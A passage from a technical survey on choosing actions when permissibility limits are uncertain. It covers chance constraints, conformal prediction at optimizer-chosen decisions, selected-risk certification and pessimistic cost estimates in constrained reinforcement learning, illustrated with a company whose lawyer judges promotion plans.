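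In the discount example, the limit $b$ was a fixed number that the company didn't know, but a treatment strategy's cost varies from patient to patient, so some patients would exceed the budget even if the planner knew everything about the strategy. Kim and Jang show why the average cost isn't enough by comparing two strategies with two stages each. Each stage costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both strategies cost 1 on average. With a budget of 1, the strategy that uses one coin toss for both stages exceeds the budget half the time, while the one that uses a separate toss for each stage exceeds it only a quarter of the time.

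#### The price of a longer list

The planner must also estimate how the costs are distributed. Suppose it has $n$ independent cost samples for each of $N$ strategies. Kim and Jang show that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every strategy that passes has a true overrun probability of at most $\varepsilon + \delta$, where

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

The proof starts from a standard inequality, under which the chance that one strategy's sampled cost distribution is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere is at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. The chance that this happens for at least one of the $N$ strategies is at most $N$ times that. Setting this bound equal to $\eta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the formula.

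Since $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, adding candidates increases $\delta$ slowly. In a trial of a phone app for reducing drinking, with 349 participants, 17 candidate policies and $\eta$ at 5%, $\delta$ is about 0.10, so a tolerance of 20% guarantees an overrun probability of at most about 30%. With a million candidates, $\delta$ would be 0.16. Halving $\delta$ takes four times as many participants.

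The Bayesian bound in the previous section doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it requires a correct prior. Kim and Jang's bound includes $\delta$ because it doesn't use a prior. It does require samples from the true cost distribution, which a planner that relies on a flawed model doesn't have.

#### Overruns and lost outcomes

Kim and Jang tested the rules in five environments. Four of these were simulated sepsis treatment, simulated tumor growth, real intensive-care records with synthetic outcomes, and aircraft engine maintenance. In those four, they could compute the true cost and outcome of every strategy. They added random errors of 15% to the estimates and set the tolerance to 20%. The table shows how often the chosen strategy's true average cost exceeded the budget, and how many percentage points of outcome (survival, for example) the planner lost compared with the best strategy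 whose average cost was within budget.

| Environment | Over budget, point estimate | Over budget, chance constraint | Outcome lost, point estimate | Outcome lost, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 0.00% | 2.5 | 16.9 |
| Tumor | 15.2% | 0.02% | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Intensive care | 7.3% | 0.00% | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| Engine maintenance | 5.3% | 0.21% | 0.4 | 9.5 |

The chance constraint almost eliminated these overruns but caused a large loss in performance. Most of that loss comes from the stricter constraint, not from estimation error. The best strategy in the comparison only has to stay within budget on average, so it can still go over budget very often. In the sepsis simulation with a budget of 12 treatments, the strategies chosen by point estimate went over 43% of the time, compared with 13% for the chance constraint. When Kim and Jang replaced the artificial errors with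 a model learned from data, more data cut the point-estimate rule's loss from 4.9 points to 0.6, while the chance constraint's loss stayed between 15.4 and 16.4.

The fifth environment was the drinking app, where the planner chose how often to send notifications. The chance constraint reduced app use only slightly there. At a budget of 15 notifications, it achieved an estimated 2.63 uses of the app, compared with 2.66 for the point-estimate rule, and lowered the estimated probability of an overrun from 15% to 11.5%. That probability also varied much less under the chance constraint when Kim and Jang resampled the participants.

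Unlike the company with its adjustable discount, these planners left much of their tolerance unused. When the tolerance was 20%, the chosen strategies in the four environments with known costs used between 30% and 58% of it on average. The planners had only about two dozen strategies to choose from, and often none was close to the threshold. In some settings, however, nearly half of the individual recommendations exceeded the tolerance. At most 0.4% exceeded $\varepsilon + \delta$.

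### When no rule is both efficient and safe

If the lawyer's uncertainty about the discount kept shrinking, the company could gradually lower its tolerated violation rate and still get ever closer to the limit. In the long run it would lose almost no profit and almost never break the law. The later version of Sun's paper (2024) shows that this isn't always possible.

Sun considers a government that uses an experiment to decide who should be eligible for a welfare program and must estimate both the program's benefits and its cost. A rule for choosing a policy is *welfare-efficient* if, as the experiment grows, the chance that the chosen policy falls short of the best affordable one by any fixed amount goes to zero. The rule is *feasible* if the chance that the chosen policy exceeds the budget also goes to zero. Either property holds *uniformly* if that chance goes to zero even for the worst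 case in a broad class of possible populations. Sun proves that no rule can be both uniformly welfare-efficient and uniformly feasible.

The proof compares populations that the experiment can't reliably tell apart. In one, the best policy costs exactly the budget and every cheaper policy is worse by at least some fixed amount, so an efficient rule must choose policies close to the best one. In the others, these policies exceed the budget by a small amount that shrinks as the experiment grows, so the data look almost the same. The rule therefore makes the same choice there and overspends.

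This result does not apply to the discount, because running it for one day less costs only one day's profit. In Sun's case, even a small step back from the budget gives up a fixed amount of welfare. This can happen when expanding a program pays for itself, for example because healthier people earn more and pay more tax. Sun cites a review that estimated a net cost of zero or less for 14 of 133 programs. The true cost curve is flat over the range where expansion is free. If it is flat exactly at the budget, the estimated curve will lie slightly below the budget half the time, and a government that trusts the estimate will overspend. The other half of the time, the estimated curve will lie slightly above the budget, and the government will forgo the free expansion. A larger experiment does not change these odds.

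Sun also simulated the choice of income limits for Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes, with data from an experiment in Oregon. The new limits could vary with the number of children in a household but were not supposed to cost more than the current policy. These are the results over 500 simulated experiments:

| Rule | Exceeds the budget | Health benefit lost | Average cost per enrollee, relative to current policy |
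|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 35.4% | 6% | −$3 |
| Tightened budget, 5% target | 8% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | −2% (a gain) | +$105 |

The tightened rule requires the estimated cost to be below the budget by a multiple of its standard error, chosen to cover all possible policies at once. Its 5% guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and in this simulation it slightly missed the target while giving up more than half of the attainable benefit. The trade-off rule uses the proportional cost described earlier, so its violation rate is high by design: it overspends whenever the estimated health benefit is worth more than the extra money.

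### Calibrated for which actions?

The quantile rule worked because the company had a calibrated belief about the limit and only one limit to act on. When an agent chooses among several uncertain limits, calibration can mean different things.

An agent's probabilities are *calibrated on average* if they match frequencies across all actions in some reference population. Of all the actions that it considers 5% likely to be impermissible, 5% are. They are *calibrated at the selected action* if they match frequencies among the actions that the agent chooses. If $p(a)$ is the stated probability that $a$ is impermissible, this requires

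$$P(m(a^*) < 0 \mid p(a^*) = p) = p .$$

The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are calibrated for the actions the agent selects, because its violation rate depends only on the actions it takes. Accurate probabilities for rejected actions can improve average calibration without preventing any violations.

Suppose the company could run any one of ten promotions, each under its own law. All ten laws set a limit of 30 days, but the company doesn't know this. The lawyer's estimates of the limits have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 days. The company subtracts 16.4 days from each estimate, so each resulting length has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. But the company runs only the longest promotion, which is too long if any of the ten is, and this happens 40% of the time. If the company had started from a correct prior for the limits, it would have shrunk the estimates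 toward 30 days and avoided the problem.

Kim and Jang found a similar failure in their intensive-care environment when they predicted costs with ridge regression. The predictions were only 5.3% too low on average across the 25 strategies, but they were up to 28% too low for four neighboring strategies and 79% too high for another. Under the chance constraint, the planner chose a strategy whose average cost exceeded the budget in 12% to 15% of cases. When Kim and Jang instead made every cost estimate 30% too low, it did so in only 6.6% of cases. The small average error did more harm because it hid large underestimates for a few strategies. For optimizers that search a continuous range, Thind and colleagues found that a safety margin covering about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the chosen decisions.

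Kim and Jang's bound and Sun's tightened rule protect the selected action with a guarantee that covers every action at once. Lam and Qian argue that such guarantees are often far too cautious. For instance, a planner might require a decision to be safe for every combination of values in a region that contains the true values with 95% probability. If a hundred independent, normally distributed quantities are uncertain, this requires a safety margin of about 11 standard deviations, when 1.64 would be enough for any single decision. Lam and Qian instead use part of the data to find the optimizer's solution at each of several safety margins, and test only those solutions on the rest of the data.

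Another approach requires accuracy only where it affects the choice. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) describes "decision calibration", meaning that estimates are accurate under the decision rules people apply to them. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that this is enough to justify taking the forecasts at face value in a given decision problem, because no other policy based on the same forecasts does better in the worst case. The theorem concerns agents that maximize expected utility, so it applies more directly to the penalty rule than to a hard limit.

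An agent that is calibrated in this way for one goal may not be calibrated for another. If the appliance company started to maximize customer numbers instead of profit, it would choose different plans, and the lawyer's probabilities could be badly wrong for those plans even though she judged every plan as before.

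## Calibration measured at the decisions an optimizer returns

Engineers can often check whether an optimizer's chosen design meets its requirements, so they can measure calibration directly at the selected action. Thind and colleagues did this for three standard design problems. The first is a reactor that turns methane into hydrogen and benzene and must produce a minimum amount of benzene. The second is the Williams-Otto plant, a model chemical plant from 1960 with a minimum product flow. The third is the Hanoi water network, which must maintain a minimum pressure at each of 31 junctions.

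In each problem, a simulator gives the true permissibility margin, but running it on every candidate would be too slow. The optimizer instead uses a surrogate, a formula or neural network fitted to a sample of simulator results. The surrogate's estimate is like the lawyer's opinion of a plan, and the simulator's result is like a court's ruling on it.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a common way to guard against a surrogate's errors. It adds a safety buffer to the permission test. Suppose the appliance company draws 99 plans at random and learns the true margin of each. The lawyer's error on a plan is $e = \hat m - m$, so a positive error means the lawyer was too lenient. The company sorts the 99 errors from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as its buffer $q$, and then admits a new plan only if $\hat m \ge q$.

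Now the company draws one more plan at random. Its error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the combined ranking, so it is at most $q$ with probability 90/100. The buffer is then said to "cover" the plan. A covered plan that passes is legal, because $m = \hat m - e \ge q - q = 0$. In general, with $n$ reviewed plans and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the buffer is the $k$-th smallest error, where

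$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

and it covers a new random plan with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The word "split" means that the reviewed plans must be separate from the ones that trained the lawyer.

The method works whether the lawyer is good or bad, and for errors with any distribution. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new plan and the old ones is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled deck. A plan that the company picked for its profit breaks this assumption.

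Even for random plans, the guarantee is only that at most 10% of all plans both pass and are illegal. If one plan in five passes, up to half of those that pass could be illegal. In the usual illustration, where the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one, the buffer is about 1.28 and 9% of the plans that pass are illegal. But among the very profitable plans, whose margins average −1, 28% of those that pass are illegal, as are 42% of those exactly at the threshold. A company with a flat prior and a 10% tolerance would choose the same buffer, so it would fail in the same way.

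### Exact coverage with any violation rate

Thind and colleagues prove that coverage at random points puts no limit on how often the optimizer's choice is impermissible. Their construction uses a unit square of possible actions, which we can describe in the company's terms.

Suppose the company chooses the length $v$ of a promotion's discount and the difficulty $u$ of cancelling, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The true margin is $m = 1 - u - v$. The lawyer considers only the length and estimates $\hat m = 1 - v$, so her error is $u$. If the reviewed plans are spread evenly over the square, the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a 90% buffer is about 0.9.

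The company may now run any promotion with $v \le 1 - q$. It always prefers a longer discount, so it picks $v = 1 - q$, where the true margin is

$$m = 1 - u - (1 - q) = q - u.$$

In some months the company also profits from making cancellation hard, so it chooses $u = 1$. The margin is then $q - 1$, and the plan is illegal. In other months it wants to attract customers with easy cancellation, so it chooses $u = 0$. The margin is then $q$, and the plan is comfortably legal. The violation rate is the share of months of the first kind, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, even though the buffer always covers exactly 90% of random plans.

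Raising the coverage to 99% doesn't change the violation rate. It moves the buffer to about 0.99, so an illegal promotion now misses by 0.01 instead of 0.1. The result doesn't depend on the lawyer being lenient. If her estimate is $\tfrac12 - v$, her errors average zero over the square, and the same choices are illegal.

### What happened in the three design problems

A theorem like this shows only what can happen. To find out what usually happens, Thind and colleagues gave the optimizer 200 problems with different costs, repeated this with five different fits of the surrogate, and ran the simulator on every design the optimizer returned.

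| | Returned designs in violation, no buffer | With a 90% buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams-Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same buffers achieved their intended coverage on random designs, between 88.9% and 94.0%. But they had almost no effect on the chosen designs, and 6 of the 15 runs had slightly more violations with the buffer than without it.

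One reason is that the surrogates already understated the margin for ordinary designs. Thind and colleagues had fitted them to do so at most training points, which left little for a buffer to correct. In two runs, the buffer was slightly negative.

But the chosen designs also tend to lie near the estimated boundary, where there is little room for error. A second experiment, on the reactor and the chemical plant, tested whether the buffer did worse on them than on other designs near the boundary. It compared random designs, the designs the optimizer returned, and matched designs, which were random designs about as close to the boundary as the returned ones. The buffer covered at least 89.5% of the random designs in all 30 runs. It covered less than 90% of the returned designs in 26 runs, and only 17% in the worst. In almost every run, it also covered a smaller share of the returned designs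 than of the matched ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

So being near the boundary explains only part of the failure. The rest comes from which part of the boundary the optimizer reaches. Where a surrogate is too lenient, the region it allows extends past the true one, and the allowed design with the best objective value will often lie in that extra area.

Thind and colleagues then added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a fixed point well inside the permitted region. As the penalty grew, coverage of the returned designs rose, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This supports the view that optimizing for value had caused the loss of coverage, though the optimizer gives little weight to value when the penalty is that strong.

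A larger buffer could raise coverage, but it made the designs worse. For the reactor, with a formula as the surrogate, a 98% buffer still covered only 63% to 80% of the returned designs. A 99% buffer covered all of them, but they were 20% to 26% worse on the optimizer's objective than those found with a 90% buffer. With a neural network as the surrogate, even a 99% buffer covered only 76% to 96%.

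### An earlier guarantee and its assumption

The reactor problem comes from *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025), which reports much better results on it. The paper's method, C-MICL, uses a buffer that is wider where the surrogate seems less accurate. The paper proves that a design that passes the method's test is truly feasible with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

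The proof requires the assumption that whether a design passes is independent of whether the buffer covers it, both among truly permitted designs and among impermissible ones. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within each of these two groups, and under independence the same bound holds for the designs that pass.

For impermissible designs, independence is a much stronger assumption than it looks. A covered design that passes is permitted, so an impermissible design that passes is never covered. But independence would require the buffer to cover at least 90% of the impermissible designs that pass. Both can be true only if no impermissible design ever passes, so the assumption already implies the conclusion and something stronger.

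Ovalle and colleagues warn that the assumption could fail if the feasible region lies disproportionately where coverage is poor, but they regard some such assumption as unavoidable. They tested it on 1,000 random points, where their neural network's buffer covered 95% of the feasible points and 89% of the infeasible ones. Because the points were random, the test doesn't measure coverage at the solutions an optimizer returns, which is where coverage was in doubt.

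Ovalle and colleagues also checked the designs that the optimizer returned for 100 reactor problems, and at least 90% were feasible with each of four types of surrogate. This conflicts with the results of Thind and colleagues, who found violations in 33% of reactor problems with C-MICL at its published setting. The mix of problems may explain much of the difference, since two of Thind and colleagues' five families of problems deliberately steer the optimizer towards designs where the surrogate's errors are large. In their second experiment, which drew its problems the way Ovalle and colleagues had, C-MICL's variable buffer with a formula as the surrogate covered 94% to 100% of returned designs in four runs out of five. The other five combinations fell short in every run. A method can do well on one set of goals and badly on another, as one would expect from the unit square.

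### Why reweighting fails at the boundary

Statisticians have a standard remedy for data that come from the wrong distribution, which is to give more weight to the cases that resemble the ones of interest. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, adapt it to a protein engineer who trains a model on known proteins and then uses the model to propose a better one. They call this situation feedback covariate shift, because the data determine which new case the engineer will ask about. Each known protein gets a weight equal to

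$$\frac{\text{probability density of proposing it}}{\text{probability density of its appearing in the original data}}.$$

With these weights, conformal prediction is valid again for the proposed protein. The method requires that any protein the engineer might propose could also have appeared in the data.

An optimizer breaks this requirement if it stops at the estimated boundary even some of the time. Those choices all have $\hat m = q$, so they lie on a single horizontal line in the unit square. A random point in the square has probability zero of landing on that line, so none of the reviewed plans will be on it, and no weighting of plans from elsewhere can turn them into a sample from the line. Thind and colleagues prove this for any surrogate whose errors have a continuous distribution, provided that the rest of the test doesn't depend on the reviewed cases.

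This obstacle arises only with continuous choices. A company that picks with some randomness from a fixed list of thirty plans could give each plan a well-defined weight, but it would still need reviewed cases of the plans it tends to pick.

### Certifying the chosen decisions

The remedy that Thind and colleagues propose is to collect the errors where they matter. They define the *selected risk* as the probability that the design returned for a random problem is impermissible, and they estimate it by solving practice problems and checking the answers. Their procedure, selected-risk calibration, goes as follows for a given sacrifice of value:

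1. Choose several buffers to compare. Thind and colleagues used five shapes, from a constant buffer to one proportional to an estimate of the surrogate's error at each point.
2. Scale the buffers so that each gives up the same amount of value on average. Otherwise the largest would tend to win.
3. Solve 300 new problems with each buffer, run the simulator on the returned designs, and keep the buffer with the fewest violations.
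4. Lock that buffer, so that nothing learned later can change it.
5. Solve another 300 new problems with the locked buffer and count the violations.
6. Certify the buffer if an upper bound on its violation rate is within the tolerated rate $\varepsilon$, and reject it otherwise. If every buffer fails, deploy none.

Step 5 needs fresh problems because the winner of step 3 won partly by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again.

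The bound in step 6 comes from the binomial distribution. If $v$ of $n$ problems end in a violation, the bound is

$$U(v) = \sup\{\, r : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, r) \le v) \ge \eta \,\},$$

the highest violation rate at which a count as low as $v$ would still have probability at least $\eta$. Thind and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 12% and certified 40 buffers in all. To keep the chance of even one false certificate below 5%, they set $\eta$ to 0.05/40. A buffer then needed 19 violations or fewer in 300 problems, although 12% of 300 is 36.

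They ran the procedure on the reactor and the chemical plant, and 28 of the 40 buffers passed. They tested 22 of these on 200 further problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5.0%. They tested eight of the rejected buffers in the same way and found violation rates between 13% and 20%, so those eight rejections were correct. When they repeated the certification with new problems, 39 of the 40 verdicts were the same. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

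These results are good, but the guarantee is weak, since a tolerance of 12% would allow about one violation in every eight decisions. Certifying a stricter bound takes more checks. For a single buffer at 95% confidence, a bound of 1% requires about 300 problems without a violation, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Choosing the buffer takes additional runs. For each level of sacrificed value, Thind and colleagues needed 1,800 simulator runs, including 1,500 to compare the five shapes.

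A certificate can only accept or reject a buffer, so someone still has to find a buffer that works. In a separate comparison, Thind and colleagues fitted a correction partly to the errors at returned designs and tested it against other methods that gave up about the same amount of value. The table shows the violation rates when every method gave up as much value as C-MICL does at its published setting.

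| Method | Methane reactor | Williams-Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted partly to returned designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, retrained with the same extra points | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Vote among five surrogates | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant buffer | 26% | 20% | 22% |

The correction did at least as well as its rival in 57 of 62 comparisons, but it required a substantial sacrifice. With a quarter of that sacrifice, its violation rate for the reactor was 42%. Keeping the optimizer inside the convex hull of the data had ruled out the engines with negative emissions, but it was less reliable for the reactor. In one set of 200 reactor problems, 63 of the designs inside the hull violated the constraints.

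#### What an average can hide

The certificate covers an average over problems, so the 12% could come from a rate of 12% in each of the five families, or 60% in one family and zero in the others.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about actions. Suppose a hospital's policy recommends surgery for one patient in ten and is wrong for 60% of them, but for only 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 7%, far below the rate for patients it recommends for surgery. The paper's method requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases where the policy takes that action. The method needs a finite list of actions and enough past cases to calibrate each one, so it does not yet cover a choice like the length of a discount.

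### When the agent itself causes the shift

An agent may have no simulator, only a record of what happened when it behaved cautiously. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a record to decide how much bolder the agent may become. The method assumes that the world stays the same when the agent's behavior changes. The agent doesn't know what a bolder action will lead to, but it knows how often its old and new policies would take that action.

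Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the old, safe policy takes action $a$, and $\pi_1(a)$ the probability under the new policy, which someone has optimized for value. The agent follows a compromise,

$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto \min\{\pi_1(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\},$$

so, before rescaling, no action can become more than $\beta$ times as likely as it was. Suppose the company used to run aggressive promotions 1% of the time and the new policy would run them 60% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it runs them 11% of the time. If half of the aggressive promotions are illegal and the rest of its plans are legal, it breaks the law 5.6% of the time, compared with 30% under the new policy.

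To choose $\beta$, the agent reweights its past record to estimate the violation rate at each value, adding one imaginary new case that it assumes to be a violation. It starts with the most cautious $\beta$ and works upward, stopping as soon as an estimate exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues, whose method this is, point out that searching all the values for the boldest policy that seems safe would favor policies whose risk happens to be underestimated. Stopping at the first failure keeps the agent from choosing a bolder policy that looks safe by luck.

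This doesn't remove the selection effect completely, since $\beta$ still depends on the data. The theorem bounds what remains. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of at most one half, the expected violation rate is at most

$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how much, in relative terms, $\beta$ would change if the agent swapped one case in its record for another. If a single unlucky case could move $\beta$ a long way, the guarantee is weak.

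In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial molecular design problem in which many sequences are infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share soon passed 80%. The method kept it near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is useful in a laboratory, where an infeasible molecule only wastes time, but such a high rate of violations would be unacceptable for most moral constraints.

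The method also requires the old policy to have some chance of taking every action the new one might take. A company that has never run an aggressive promotion has no record of them to reweight, and it can create one only by running such promotions, a few of which may be illegal. The practice problems in selected-risk calibration avoid this difficulty because people can find out that the reactor would fail without building it.

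Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, start from the same observation, that an action changes which outcome occurs. As with the ten promotions, covering each action's outcome separately does not guarantee coverage for the action the agent takes. Zheng and Jin therefore decide in advance that the agent will take the action with the best worst case, and they calibrate for whichever action this rule picks.

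### From reactors to permissions

The unit-square argument applies as much to the lawyer whose checklist omits how long customers wait to cancel as it does to any surrogate, because it doesn't depend on chemistry. The figures, such as 17% coverage, come from a few surrogates and problem sets, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from lawyers.

The remedy is harder to transfer because it depends on the simulator. The company's nearest equivalent would be to write 300 realistic briefs, let its usual process pick a plan for each, and send only the chosen plans to a panel of senior lawyers. Reviewing 300 random drafts instead would cost as much and, by the theorem, might reveal nothing about the plans the company carries out.

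The certificate would then depend on how well the panel recognizes illegal plans. If the panel recognizes only half of them, the true rate may be 24% when the certified rate is 12%. If its members learned the same mistaken doctrine as the company's lawyer, they could find no violations in 300 briefs, and the company could, with the settings above, certify a rate of 2.2% whatever the true rate is.

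Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that using a second model to evaluate decisions can give badly wrong results. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of employment, and designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. A common evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how the refugees would have fared elsewhere, still showed gains of around 60%. They also prove that such false gains can arise when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and even when one model chooses the assignments and a separately trained one evaluates them, because both models can be biased in the same direction for unusual assignments. Of the 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

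It therefore isn't enough for the second lawyer's errors to be independent of the first's. She must also be right on average about the chosen plans, and the only sure way to check is to compare her verdicts with the truth for plans like those. For legal questions, court rulings provide a little of that truth. For a disputed moral question, the best available check may be a longer and more careful review, which can expose hasty mistakes but not errors that remain after reflection.

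The certificate also depends on future problems resembling the practice ones. Thind and colleagues show that if the mix of problems changes, the selected risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of problems. If one brief in ten comes from a new line of business, a certified risk of 12% could become 22%. A different optimizer also needs a new certificate, even for the same problems, because it may return different designs. The company would therefore have to repeat the certification whenever it hired a more inventive marketing team.

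This condition is especially hard to meet for AI agents because developers keep updating them. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal methods to agents that operate phone apps. It targets the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes, which is close to the selected risk. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) addresses the updates by maintaining a running certificate for the error rate among the cases that a language model acts on. The certificate stays valid while training continues. The method is designed for models that learn from verifiable rewards, where each answer can be reliably marked right or wrong, but the company has no reliable way to mark a discount as fair or misleading.

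## Deliberately pessimistic estimates of permissibility

An agent can also treat every action as somewhat less permissible than it looks. Researchers have tried this with AI agents that learn by trial and error under a limit on some kind of harm, such as collisions. They run most of these agents in simulations, so they can measure the harm an agent actually causes and compare it with the agent's own estimate.

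### How learning agents underestimate costs

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit $d$. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected total cost from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The permissibility margin is $d - Q_C(s,a)$. The agent estimates $Q_C$ with a neural network called a cost critic, and when the critic's estimate is too low, the estimated margin is too high.

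An agent that is over its limit changes its behavior to bring the estimated cost down, so it looks for the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are the true costs plus errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero, then

$$E\big[\min_a \,(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

This is the optimizer's curse applied to costs, where the lowest estimate tends to be too low.

The error can then grow, because a critic learns partly from its own estimates. Its training target for an action is the immediate cost $c$ plus the estimated cost of the best next action, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one:

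$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat Q_C(s',a').$$

An underestimate for a later action lowers the estimate for the action before it, and so on backwards. If taking the minimum lowered the estimate by $b$ at every step, the total error would reach $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99b$ at the common setting of $\gamma = 0.99$. The actual error is smaller because agents don't minimize cost at every step.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent searching for reward can take actions that exceed the cost limit. Some rewarding actions pass the permission test only because the critic underestimates their cost. The agent takes them, and their low cost estimates feed into the targets for earlier actions.

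*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already measured the problem in SAC-Lag, a standard method that subtracts a penalty for estimated cost from the reward. To find the true cost, the researchers ran the agent's current policy for 100 complete attempts at the task and averaged the results. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often exceeded its cost limit. SAC-Lag adjusts the penalty by comparing the estimated cost with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move the penalty in the wrong direction.

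Gao and colleagues tested two other methods: CPO, which restricts how much the agent's behavior can change in one update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty with a technique from control engineering. They compared each method's cost estimates with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training in several environments, so the bias isn't limited to SAC-Lag.

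### Raising the estimated cost

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several critics on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and to use an upper bound in place of a single estimate:

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{upper}}(s,a) = \text{mean of the critics' estimates} + k \cdot \text{their standard deviation}.$$

The more the critics' estimates for an action differ, the higher the agent assumes its cost to be. In most tasks, the agent had four or six critics and $k$ was 0.5. With $k = 0$, violations were much more common, and on two robot navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within its limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered the cost further, but too large a $k$ also limited the reward. The full method, CAL, adds a second penalty that stabilizes training. The critics' estimates then move closer together, and the agent can gradually move nearer to the limit.

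In another test, on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, CAL had to maximize total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. Its violation rate in the fourth week was still 17.3%, but the rates for four other methods were higher, at 19.5% to 23.1%. CAL also brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them.

Another way to be pessimistic is to use the highest of several critics' cost estimates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with four critics, so that one low estimate can't make an action look safe, and describes it as a heuristic. How well it works depends on how correlated the critics' errors are. If the errors are normal and independent, all four critics underestimate the cost 6% of the time. If half of the error variance is shared, they do so 20% of the time, and if all of it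 is shared, 50%. Gao and colleagues found that taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to remaining correlation between the networks.

#### Where to add the pessimism

Gao and colleagues' own method, MICE, keeps a memory of situations in which the agent incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to any situation that resembles them, and reduces the addition when the critic starts to overestimate. They tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In the four tasks with a speed limit, it had no violations at any point in training. In the four navigation tasks, it had significantly fewer violations than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. (A violation here means that the average total cost of an episode exceeds the limit, so an agent can comply and still incur some costs.)

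They also replaced the memory with a constant addition of 3, 5 or 15. The agents performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So a larger addition doesn't guarantee fewer violations, and it matters where the agent applies its caution. The appliance company could imitate MICE by distrusting plans that resemble those the courts have struck down.

This memory contains only situations where something has already gone wrong. In these experiments, the simulator reported every cost exactly. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

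#### The price in driving tests

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested several methods in a driving simulator. The table shows the results for overtaking on a two-lane highway. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | Timeouts in 2,000 test runs | Collisions and off-road events in training |
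|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 2 | 1,570 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |

ORAC halved the collisions compared with CAL, but the car failed to arrive in 44% of runs. COX-Q, Li and colleagues' own method, had about as few collisions and no timeouts, so ORAC's extra caution added almost no safety. The two methods used the same kind of critic here and differed in how they explored during training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on this task, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

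An agent that avoids every uncertain action never learns which ones are safe. To address this, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces ORAC, which gives the agent a separate exploration policy based on optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. In the overtaking task, ORAC had about twice as many unsafe events during training as the other methods. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) avoids some of that risk by using a policy already known to be safe. The agent explores optimistically in a simulation, but in the real environment it switches to the safe policy early enough to stay within a pessimistic bound on cost. The bound tightens as data accumulate.

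### The most alarming plausible theory

Disagreement between critics only roughly indicates how wrong they could be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses explicit theories of the world and rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high.

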